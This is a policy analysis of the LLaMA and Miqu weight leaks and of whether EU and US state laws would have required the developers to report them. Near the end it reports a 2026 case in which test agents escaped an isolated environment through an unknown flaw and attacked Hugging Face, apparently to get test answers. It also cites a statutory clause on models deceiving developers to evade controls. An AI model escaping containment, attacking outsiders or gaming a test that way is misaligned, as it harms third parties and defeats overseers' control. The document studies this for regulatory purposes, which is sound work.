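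Mensch described Miqu as an old model that Mistral had "distributed quite openly", and wrote that Mistral had made it to start work quickly with "a few selected customers". These descriptions could both be true if few companies had the model but Mistral placed few restrictions on them, in which case more people could have leaked it than "a few" suggests. Mensch said that pretraining had finished on the day Mistral released its 7B model, in late September 2023, so Miqu was about four months old when it leaked. On some tests, it still performed nearly as well as the company's best product. A notice telling an authority that Miqu was an old model would therefore have been accurate but misleading.

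Finally, Mensch said that Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2, meaning that it continued training the weights Meta had openly released instead of starting from random numbers. Of all his claims, this one has the best outside support. Miqu has the architecture of a Llama model and is about the size of the largest Llama 2, and its unusual theta is what one would expect if Mistral had trained it much further on longer texts. The claim also means that Meta did part of the training, so any law that measures a model by its training compute must specify whose compute to count.

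Mensch did not call the model Mistral Medium in his post. Second State wrote that many people took the post as a subtle confirmation, and Smol AI announced that Miqu was "confirmed to be an early Mistral-medium checkpoint". Smol AI's claim may well be right, given how similar the answers were, but Mensch did not confirm it in the post.

### Attribution instead of removal

Meta had responded to its leak with takedown notices. Mensch, the head of Mistral, instead suggested on Miqu Dev's page that the anonymous uploader "might consider attribution". The repository's history on Hugging Face lists this as a change to the model's description, which Mensch proposed and Miqu Dev accepted. Afterwards the description began with "Leaked from" above a large M in block characters, apparently Mistral's logo. Neither of them had touched the weights. VentureBeat treated the suggestion as a comment, and The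 Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* treated it as a joke.

The Miqu Dev account was still active on 4 February, four days after Mensch's statement, when it accepted a proposal from another user, modster, to put a video on the page (*Add miku.mp4 to the readme*).

There is no sign that Mistral ever asked Hugging Face to remove the files, and The Decoder reported that the company appeared to have no plans to do so. All three files were still on the page in April 2025, and a mirror of the page from May 2026 still offered commands for downloading them. Hugging Face had removed copies of LLaMA when Meta asked, so it would probably have done the same for Mistral. The only complaint on record is *Ethical issue(s)*, which concerns 152334H's converted copy. BarraHome, a user with no known connection to Mistral, reported the copy as stolen from the company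 on 7 February and closed the report the same day.

Leaving the files up did not make them an official release. Users asked what licence applied and whether Meta's terms for Llama 2 carried over, and one pointed out that without a licence the model was proprietary by default. The makers of at least one derivative model still describe its source as leaked. Mensch's tolerance makes it harder to call a download in 2026 unauthorised, but it has no bearing on the original posting, which is the event a reporting rule would cover.

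Most commenters under Mensch's edit thanked him, and several called the affair a public-relations triumph. One objected angrily that the model was stolen and that an early-access version might have serious faults Mistral had not yet found. Others told this commenter to calm down. The objection was fair, because Mensch had not said what safety testing the model had been through. But a company receiving this much praise has little reason to treat the leak as an incident, let alone report it.

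Neither Mensch nor the press accounts identified the customer or the employee, and none of the accounts mentioned a public authority. Mistral may have dealt with the customer privately, and it may have spoken to French officials, but Mensch's post on X is the only known notice.

### The customer's place in the reporting chain

According to Mensch, the leaker worked for one of Mistral's customers. A rule that binds developers would have put the duty to report on Mistral, but the customer's managers could have found out first, from the employee, from colleagues who recognised the file or from their own download logs. Whether they did is unknown. The employee knew from the start, but it would be odd to treat a leaker's own knowledge as the employer's.

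Suppose a law requires developers to report a leak within 72 hours of learning about it, and a customer discovers a leak on its own premises. The customer investigates for two weeks before telling the developer, which files its notice on the last permitted day. The authority then learns of the leak 17 days after the customer did, even though nobody has broken the law.

The customer also has reasons to delay telling the developer about a leak. Reporting it means admitting that the customer failed to protect the file, and the customer may lose its early access or face a claim for damages. The GDPR requires contractors to report data breaches to the company whose instructions they follow, but this duty doesn't quite fit an early-access customer, which uses the model for its own purposes. A legislator would have to decide that holding another company's weights is enough to create a duty to report.

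A developer could instead use its contracts to require customers to report a loss to it, for instance within 24 hours. This is quicker to arrange, but it depends on the developer wanting to know. Legislators could give developers a strong reason to insist on prompt notice, and to choose customers carefully, by treating what a customer knows as known to the developer. That would sometimes be unfair, since a developer could miss a reporting deadline before it had heard of the loss. A milder rule would penalise only developers whose contracts didn't require notice.

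More customers mean more people who could leak a model, and there are many more of these people than there are companies. In 2026 Anthropic limited early access to its Mythos model to about 40 companies, and outsiders still got in. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people across those companies had probably had access, and that a leak "was bound to happen". His reasoning is persuasive, but the case is an imperfect example because, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the outsiders used the credentials of a contractor who worked for Anthropic itself, and they gained access to the model but not its weights.

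If the customer did not tell Mistral about the leak, its silence may have caused little delay. Miqu Dev had written Mistral's name on a public page, and by 30 January people on X were comparing the model with Mistral Medium. Mistral could compare the files with its own in an afternoon to confirm whether they matched. Mensch's statement came three to five days after the posting, depending on whether the weights went up on 28 or 26 January. A 72-hour reporting period that began with the posting would have ended between 29 and 31 January, so a notice sent on the day of the statement could have been on time or two days late. If the period began when Mistral was reasonably certain of the leak, the same notice would probably have been early.

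The customer's notice would have mattered far more if the employee had sold the file privately. Mistral would then have had no public page to find, and the customer might have been the only organisation able to report the loss.

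## European Union rules applied to the two leaks

The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents since 2 August 2025. LLaMA leaked 29 months before that date and Miqu 18 months before it. Had the duty existed at the time, it would almost certainly not have covered either leak, because both models were trained with far less computing power than the Act's threshold. The duty might cover a leak of a model above the threshold, depending on whether a leak counts as a serious incident before anyone has come to harm.

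### The duty in the Act and the deadlines in the Code

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task. In the Act, systemic risk means large-scale risk from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The provider is normally the developer that puts the model on the market under its own name. Under paragraph 1(c), it must track and document serious incidents. It must also report relevant information about them and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate.

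*Article 3*(49) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not list the loss of model weights.

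The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets reporting deadlines in days, which Article 55 does not. *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the Code as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared to help developers show that they comply with the Act. Measure 9.3 gives signatories four deadlines for an initial report, depending on the consequences of their model's involvement.

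| Event | Initial report due within | Does Article 3(49) list it? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of model weights | 5 days | No |
| Death of a person | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Yes |

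Each period starts when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident. The deadlines also apply if the signatory suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the event.

Under Measure 9.2, the initial report gives the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence that the model was involved, the developer's response and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. If the developer doesn't yet know some of this, it says so in the report. It can leave the root cause and any patterns it found in monitoring until later. While the incident remains unresolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of resolution.

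The European Commission issued a form for reporting serious incidents on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, notes the Commission's assurance that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. The assurance matters to developers because a report of lost weights is also evidence that their security failed.

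The Commission could not enforce these duties in their first year. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, after which the Commission can demand information, obtain access to a model or order a recall. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so LLaMA and Miqu would still be in this transition period in October 2026 even if they were large enough to qualify. The Code is voluntary, so the Commission enforces only the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left Article 55 and the definition of a serious incident unchanged.

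### How far the models fell below the threshold

Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates a language model's training compute from its size and the amount of text it was trained on:

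training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training takes per weight for each token. The computer first multiplies by the weight and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about four more.

For the largest LLaMA, the formula gives 6 × 65.2 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about one-eighteenth of the threshold. The four LLaMA models together come to about 9.4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold.

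Even if the formula's estimate is too low, the hardware Meta used could not have reached 10^25 operations in training LLaMA. An A100 chip can perform at most about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second at the precision normally used for training, so Meta's 2,048 chips could have done at most about 1.2 × 10^24 in the 21 days that training took.

Miqu's training compute is harder to estimate because Mistral has not said how much text it used. Mensch said that Mistral retrained the model from Llama 2, and Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens. That took about 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Even if all of Meta's compute counts towards Miqu's total, Mistral would have had to add about 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP to reach the threshold. For a model of Miqu's size, that would take roughly 22 trillion more tokens, eleven times as many as Meta used.

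Mistral had little time to do this. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and by Mensch's account Miqu's pretraining ended in late September, about ten weeks later. If its chips ran at the speed Meta's did when training LLaMA, Mistral would have needed about 10,000 A100s running continuously, five times as many as Meta used. Newer chips would have reduced the number, but a start-up founded that spring is very unlikely to have trained Miqu on anything like this scale.

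Mistral probably would have counted as Miqu's provider, because Mensch's description suggests that the company made substantial changes to Meta's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model does not automatically take on all of a provider's obligations. If Mistral's changes had been minor, it might not have been Miqu's provider, and it would make little sense to expect Meta to report the loss of a version it had never held.

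The compute threshold is only a presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 floating-point operations. Article 3 defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. In the first days of March 2023, a regulator could have argued that LLaMA met this definition, because Touvron and colleagues had called its largest version competitive with the best models of DeepMind and Google. That argument became much weaker on 14 March, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Miqu came out ten months after GPT-4 and did not match it in tests where users compared the two.

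Both models would also have had to be on the EU market. According to the European Commission's text, this means that the developer supplied the model there in the course of a commercial activity, even if free of charge. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Meta could have relied on this exclusion because it had offered LLaMA to approved researchers under a noncommercial licence. A regulator might have answered that Meta is a commercial company and that industrial laboratories could also apply for access. Mistral would have found it harder to call Miqu a research project because it had given the model to customers, although it is not publicly known whether any of them were in the EU.

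This condition matters more for a model that leaks before its release, because a thief who posts it online does not place it on the market for the developer. But the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer can also place a model on the market by building it into its own AI system and putting that system into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, unless the model poses systemic risk. A developer that already uses a powerful unreleased model in its own work may therefore have the duty to report.

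### Whether copying a file is reportable

Suppose LLaMA and Miqu had been above the threshold and on the market, and both developers had signed the Code. The Code's only trigger that mentions weights is a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights".

The AI Office's Code defines exfiltration as any access to weights, or transfer of them, "from their secure storage" by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself. This is broader than the usual sense of taking weights out of the developer's systems. The storage doesn't have to belong to the developer, so a customer's protected server could count. The definition also includes "associated assets", and the Code treats different versions of a model as the same model for most purposes, so Mistral could not easily have argued that Miqu fell outside the rule because the leaked files were quantised.

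The first posting of LLaMA still fits this definition badly. If llamanon was an approved researcher, Meta had authorised the download, and llamanon then shared a copy from a private computer. Presser's download fits much better, because he took the weights directly from Meta's servers without approval, as did anyone who used his script before the link stopped working. Meta might have replied that a server which sends files to anyone with the right link is not "secure storage", but that would have been awkward for a company with a legal duty to protect its model. Read literally, the Code could have required Meta to report Presser's download on 4 or 5 March but not the posting that made it possible.

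Mensch did not say whether the employee had permission to use the files, so it is unclear whether the Miqu leak counts as exfiltration. It does if the employee took them from a server without permission. If the employee was allowed to work with the files and then published them, it is doubtful whether they were an "unauthorised actor", even though nobody had authorised the publication.

The Code does not limit serious cybersecurity breaches to exfiltration, because its glossary says that "including" introduces a list of minimum examples. A signatory could therefore have to report other breaches. Unauthorised redistribution is a borderline case, because a researcher can violate a licence without defeating any security measure. However, the glossary's definition of insider threats covers accidental leakage, which suggests that the Code treats careless handling as a security problem too.

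The phrase "involvement of their model" poses a further difficulty because it most naturally describes a model that does something, such as writing the code for an attack. Measure 9.2 supports this reading, since it requires the root-cause analysis to describe the outputs that led to the incident and the inputs that produced them. When a person copies a file, there are no such outputs or inputs.

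The more sensible reading of the Code is that a model is also involved when it is the thing taken, so this phrase should not have excused Meta or Mistral from reporting. If a model had to act to be involved, the Code's reference to unauthorised actors would apply only when the model helped someone steal its own weights. It is hard to believe that the reference was included only to cover so rare a case.

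The Act's definition of a serious incident is a much greater obstacle. All the reporting measures in the Code concern serious incidents, and under its glossary the Act's definition prevails whenever the Code uses a term from Article 3. On a strict reading, a developer therefore has to report lost weights only if the loss leads to one of the harms in Article 3(49). The five-day deadline would still have some effect. If thieves used stolen weights to cause serious property damage, for instance, the developer would have five days to report it instead of fifteen.

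The structure of the Act also favours the strict reading. Article 55 covers incident reporting in paragraph 1(c) and cybersecurity in paragraph 1(d). Recital 115 separates them too, listing leaks under cybersecurity. Its sentence on reporting, in the AI Act Service Desk text, concerns incidents that "the development or use of the model causes". The legislators evidently knew that weights could leak, and they responded with a duty to protect them. Article 3(49) also refers to an incident of an AI *system*, and a file of weights is not a system until somebody combines it with software to run it.

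On a broader reading, any serious cybersecurity breach is reportable, whether or not harm follows. An ordinary reader would read Measure 9.3 this way, because it lists the breach beside deaths and damaged infrastructure without mentioning additional harm. Similarly, act legal repeats the five-day deadline without mentioning additional harm. The broader reading is also more practical, because a developer that waits for proof of harm may never report the breach.

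No official guidance appears to have settled the point. Latham & Watkins listed the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on reporting incidents involving high-risk AI systems, but expressly excluded the separate duty for general-purpose models. The strict reading is probably stronger in law, because a voluntary code cannot widen a duty that legislators have defined. If it is right, neither leak would have been reportable on the facts known at the time, since nobody had documented the kind of harm that Article 3(49) requires. Some of the proposals discussed later avoid this problem because they do not require proof of harm.

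The Code gives the AI Office another way to learn of a leak that has harmed nobody. Before releasing a model, a signatory must write a Model Report that explains why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and how the signatory protects the weights. Measure 7.6 requires an update when there are reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined this justification. One example is a near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. If a developer had justified the risks partly by its control over a closed model, losing the weights would almost certainly require an update.

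This is slower than an incident report. The signatory has "a reasonable amount of time" to complete the update, and then five business days to give it to the AI Office. The news might take weeks to arrive, but the developer could not withhold it merely because nobody had yet been harmed.

### What signing the Code changes

Mistral reportedly signed the Code in 2025, while Meta refused. Under Article 55, a developer that does not follow an approved code or a European standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Meta therefore has the same legal duty as Mistral to report serious incidents, but has not promised to meet the Code's five-day deadline or to update a Model Report.

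Meta's decision not to sign the Code might make little difference for an event that clearly meets the Act's definition of a serious incident, because the Commission could reasonably ask why Meta needed longer to report than the companies that had signed. The decision would matter a great deal for a leak without known harm. The broader reading, which covers such leaks, depends entirely on the wording of the Code, so Meta could cite Article 3(49) and not report. Mistral would have a harder time explaining its silence, because it accepted a text that lists the exfiltration of weights.

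### The five-day deadlines

If the Code applied to both leaks and the loss of the weights was enough to trigger it, the five-day deadline would depend on when each company became aware of what had happened. The five days are presumably calendar days, because the Code refers to "business days" elsewhere.

| Leak | Possible date of awareness | Initial report due |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 2 March 2023, when llamanon posted the torrent | 7 March |
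| LLaMA | 3 March, the date most press reports gave for the leak | 8 March |
| LLaMA | 6 March, when Meta requested takedowns | 11 March |
| Miqu | 26 January 2024, the earliest likely date of the upload | 31 January |
| Miqu | 28 January, the date VentureBeat reported | 2 February |
| Miqu | 31 January, when Mensch made his statement | 5 February |

If Meta had notified the AI Office on 6 March, and Mistral on 31 January, both would have met the Code's deadline, whichever date of awareness is correct. Under the 72-hour rule considered earlier, Mistral's notice could have been two days late. The Code's two extra days therefore make the uncertainty about awareness irrelevant, provided that a company notifies the authority on the day it first acts publicly. If neither company told any authority, and the Code had applied, Meta would have been late by 12 March at the latest and Mistral by 6 February.

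The AI Office's Code does not define awareness, but Measure 9.1 makes late discovery harder to excuse by committing signatories to look for incidents in sources such as media reports and social media posts. A company that has made this commitment can't easily claim it missed signs like the torrent request on Meta's GitHub page or the posts on X comparing Miqu with Mistral Medium, though these don't prove that either Meta or Mistral knew of its leak.

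Measure 9.1 also requires signatories to make it easier for users and companies that build on their models to report incidents to the developer or the authorities. Mistral would have had to give its early-access customers a way to tell the company about a leak, though the Code would not have obliged them to do so.

Meta could have filled in most of an initial report within five days. It knew which models had leaked and how it had distributed them, and it was already asking websites to remove copies. It could have left the harm blank and given no end date. The request for recommendations would have been harder to answer, since authorities could do little to retrieve the files. Mistral's report would have been shorter, but it might have been more informative than Mensch's post, because the chain of events would have had to include how the customer's employee obtained the model, if Mistral knew.

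The timing of the later reports depends on when a leak counts as resolved. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, "if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. A developer can therefore close the case while copies remain in circulation, which avoids the problem with counting from the end of a leak. The definition also gives the developer considerable control over the date. If Meta had considered the LLaMA leak resolved on 21 March, when GitHub processed its copyright notice, its final report, including a root-cause analysis, would have been due by 20 May. That was 17 days before the two senators wrote to ask many of the questions the report would have covered.

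### The exemption for models weaker than a public one

Commitment 6, a separate part of the Code, requires signatories to protect their weights against outside attackers, insiders and other threats. It exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model the public can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free.

The largest LLaMA would not have qualified for this exemption before it leaked, if CyberScoop was right that the public had nothing more powerful. Miqu's case is less clear, because it beat the downloadable Mixtral on EQ-Bench but lost to it on the German data protection exams. The Code does not say how to compare two models that are each better at different things, so it would have been risky for Mistral to treat Miqu as inferior and leave it unprotected.

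The leaks could have changed which models developers had to protect under Commitment 6. The commitment refers to weights that are "publicly available for download", without specifying that the developer must have released them. Read literally, it exempts models weaker than a leaked model, just as it exempts those weaker than an open one. Once the largest LLaMA was on a torrent, Meta would no longer have had to protect the three smaller versions, even if they had not been in the same torrent. Nor would any other signatory have had to protect a model weaker than the largest LLaMA.

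Mistral would have benefited less from the Miqu leak, because the Code treats each version of a model separately for this comparison and the public had only quantised copies. If the full-precision original performed better than these copies, Mistral would have had to keep protecting it.

The exemption applies only to the Code's security measures, under Commitment 6. Commitment 9, on reporting incidents, has no such exemption, so a signatory might have to report the loss of a file that Commitment 6 did not require it to protect. The signatory could still argue that the breach was not "serious", because the public already had a better model.

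## California, New York and Illinois laws applied to the two leaks

The EU's rules leave it unclear whether a developer must report lost weights before anyone is harmed. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require a report only if the loss leads to a death or an injury. All three laws came after the LLaMA and Miqu leaks. If they had been in force, neither Meta nor Mistral would have had to report, because both models were far too small for the laws to cover and nobody is known to have been hurt.

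### One definition in three states

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July, according to *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft.

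Each law requires developers of "frontier models" to report "critical safety incidents". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's database of AI legislation, covers "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" of a frontier model, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury".

Developers must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialized, and any loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The last kind of critical safety incident, which requires no actual harm, occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a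 test designed to provoke it does not count.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 19 May, both repeat the weights clause word for word. The amendment is not the signed law, but Arnold and Llerena write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that the three laws define a critical safety incident identically.

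Commentators have been less consistent. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) keeps the injury condition, while MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* lists unauthorised access to weights as reportable without mentioning injury. The grammar leaves a little room for the second reading, because the condition could apply only to exfiltration, the last item before it. But a developer would then have to report unauthorised access even if it caused no injury, while exfiltration would be reportable only if it did.

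The history of the California bill also supports the stricter reading. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) says that legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, partly by limiting some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill.

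| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having grounds for a reasonable belief, that it occurred | 72 hours after having grounds for a reasonable belief that it occurred |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
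| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

The codified text on CounselStack, a legal database, confirms California's deadlines and recipient. *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, the bill sponsor's statement published by Illinois Senate Democrats after the signing, gives the same deadlines and recipients for Illinois as the amendment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start date for both Illinois and New York. In October 2026, only California's reporting duty is in force.

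The 24-hour rule does not require a developer to report a dangerous leak before anyone is hurt. It applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk, and a loss of weights becomes a critical safety incident only after a death or an injury. If a developer learned that a thief was about to use its model in an attack, the weights clause would not require it to warn anybody. Once the first person was hurt, the developer would have 24 hours to report the risk that others would be hurt.

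### Where each leak drops out

These laws would not cover either leak, because both models fall below the compute threshold. By the earlier estimates, the largest LLaMA used about 1/180 of the required compute. For Miqu to reach the threshold, Mistral would have had to add almost 120 times the compute that Meta had spent on Llama 2.

Unlike the EU's Act, the state laws indicate whose compute counts. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes that a developer makes to an existing model, so Meta's work on Llama 2 would apparently have counted towards Miqu's total. Under the Illinois amendment, the original developer is not responsible for a version made by an unaffiliated company. Meta would therefore not have had to report the loss of Miqu, even if Miqu had been large enough to be covered.

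New York's law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A leak could have brought a French company's model under the law, because a copy that somebody downloads and runs in Brooklyn is literally operating in New York.

If both models had passed the threshold, both leaks would probably have counted as unauthorised access to the weights or exfiltration of them. The clause refers to access to the weights, not to the developer's computers. The person who posted LLaMA may have had permission to hold it, but Meta had not approved most of the strangers who downloaded the torrent, and Presser took his copy from Meta's own servers. The same reasoning applies to everyone who downloaded Miqu from Hugging Face before Mensch's statement. The laws define a model weight as a number that training adjusts and that helps determine the model's output. Miqu's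 leaked weights fit that definition fairly well, though Mistral might have objected that they were rounded copies.

Both leaks also fail at the last step, resulting harm. The misuse documented after the LLaMA leak was unpleasant or fraudulent, and none of the accounts of either leak describes a death or bodily injury. Someone may have been hurt without anyone tracing the injury to a leaked model, but a developer cannot report an injury it has not discovered. Financial loss would not satisfy the weights clause. If criminals used stolen weights to empty a thousand bank accounts, the developer would have nothing to report unless the damage exceeded $1 billion and met the other conditions for a catastrophic risk.

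California and Illinois also encourage developers to report critical safety incidents involving smaller models. This would hardly have changed anything in 2023 or 2024, because a leak counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes injury.

### When notices would have been due

Due dates for the two leaks require two pretences: that the models were large enough, and that the leak alone was reportable.

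| Leak | Possible date of awareness | Due in California | Due in New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 2 March 2023, when llamanon posted the torrent | 17 March | 5 March |
| LLaMA | 6 March, when Meta requested takedowns | 21 March | 9 March |
| Miqu | 26 January 2024, the earliest likely date of the upload | 10 February | 29 January |
| Miqu | 28 January, the date VentureBeat reported | 12 February | 31 January |
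| Miqu | 31 January, when Mensch made his statement | 15 February | 3 February |

A notice sent on the day each company first acted publicly would have met California's deadline with at least ten days to spare. In New York and Illinois, Meta's notice could have been a day late and Mistral's two days late, depending on what each company knew and when.

New York and Illinois make it harder to delay reporting by investigating slowly, because the 72 hours start once the developer has learned enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if it is still investigating. New York's text also mentions 72 hours from a "determination", which a developer might cite to justify waiting for a formal finding. That reading would make the reference to reasonable belief almost pointless, and the Illinois amendment omits "determination".

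Restoring the injury condition could delay the due dates by months. Suppose a thief posts a frontier model's weights in March, somebody uses them to injure a person in November, and the police tell the developer on 1 December. The California notice is due on 16 December, nine months after the posting. By then the police already know about the injury, and anyone who wanted the weights has had time to copy them.

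The notice would also be short. Under all three texts, a developer reports the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Mistral could have complied with a notice shorter than Mensch's post on X, and without saying how many customers held the model. The three states can share reports with other public bodies, but none requires the developer to explain in its first notice how the weights got out.

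Only the developer has a duty to report. A university laboratory that lost its copy of LLaMA, or the customer whose employee leaked Miqu, would not have had to tell a state. Members of the public can also submit reports, so the user who asked Meta to add a torrent link to its GitHub page could have sent that link to the authorities. California's Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

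Smaller companies would have risked little by not reporting a leak. New York's civil penalties for failing to report, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Mistral was less than a year old when Miqu leaked, and its revenue was almost certainly far below that threshold.

### The clause New York passed in June 2025

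New York's legislature had first passed a broader rule. *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025) announced the Senate's vote on 12 June 2025. *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (AGORA, 2025) required developers to report the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape of the model weights". Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the clause in the same terms.

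"Misappropriation" describes both leaks better than any term in the later laws. A researcher who shares a licensed file has misappropriated it, even if nobody broke into a computer, and so has an employee who publishes a model that their employer received in confidence. "Inadvertent release" would have covered an engineer who left a storage folder open, so with both terms, coverage would hardly have depended on how the weights leaked.

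The June text required the incident to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", but not proof of harm. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through either a weapon of mass destruction or a serious crime that a model committed with no meaningful human intervention. Probably neither leak provided such evidence. The spam and phishing that Ladish predicted after the LLaMA leak fall well short of critical harm. Clark warned that nobody knew what these models could do, which was a good reason to investigate but not evidence of increased risk. Miqu was weaker than GPT-4, and none of the tests that users reported suggested it could help anyone build a weapon.

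The clause could matter much more for a leak in 2026. If a developer's own tests had shown that a model could help build a biological weapon, the theft of its weights would be strong evidence of increased risk on the day it happened. The developer would have 72 hours to tell the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division, even if the thief had not yet used the file.

This question would not have arisen for either leak, because the June text also had a threshold of 10^26 operations and added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Training the largest LLaMA took roughly a million chip-hours, which would have cost about $5 million even at $5 an hour. The law also covered models made by distilling a frontier model, but only if the original exceeded the same thresholds, so that provision would not have applied either.

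The broad clause did not last. City & State New York (2025) reported that Hochul had agreed to sign the bill on condition that legislators essentially rewrote it, using California's law as the base. AGORA dates the bill's enactment to 19 December 2025, and under its terms it took effect 90 days later, on 19 March 2026. Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March. The broader duty may therefore have been in force for about a week, unless the replacement changed the start date retrospectively. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their previous level and delayed enforcement until January 2027.

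### Arnold and Llerena's case for reporting theft without harm

A different kind of incident tested the shared definition in July 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack came from agents built on two of its own models, one of them unreleased, during an internal test of their hacking ability. According to Arnold and Llerena, the researchers had switched off safety filters and confined the agents to an isolated environment. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to obtain the answers to the test.

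Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI was arguably not required to report any of this. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the clause on deception could apply, and they found reason to doubt that each part of it was met. The agents had bypassed restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this. The test was designed to measure hacking, though probably not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest part to show was that the incident demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

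Their account does not describe a theft of model weights, so the breach is only indirect evidence about leaks. But it shows the same weakness in the laws, which is that a developer has no duty to report an incident until it knows how dangerous the incident is, even though the purpose of the report is to find that out. Arnold and Llerena argue that model theft and loss of control should be reportable "even in the absence of harm", because under a law that covers only disasters, a government would receive little information it would not get anyway. They think the laws could cover a wider range of events with little extra work, because the required notices are so brief.

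Developers should have to report stolen weights even if no one has been injured. An injury condition makes some sense for a malfunction, which a company can often fix before it hurts anyone. But a developer cannot recall stolen weights, so an authority that waits for an injury loses its only chance to prepare. Removing the condition would still not have covered the LLaMA or Miqu leaks, because both models would fall below the compute threshold.

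A federal proposal comes close to what Arnold and Llerena want. Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would give developers seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce about evidence that someone has exfiltrated or "materially compromised" a model's weights, with no need to show injury. The Secretary would decide which models to cover, giving particular weight to their capabilities, and a Secretary in 2023 might well have decided that LLaMA posed no significant risk to national security or public safety. The bill defines weights to include anything sufficient to "substantially reproduce" a model, which would probably have covered the quantised Miqu files.

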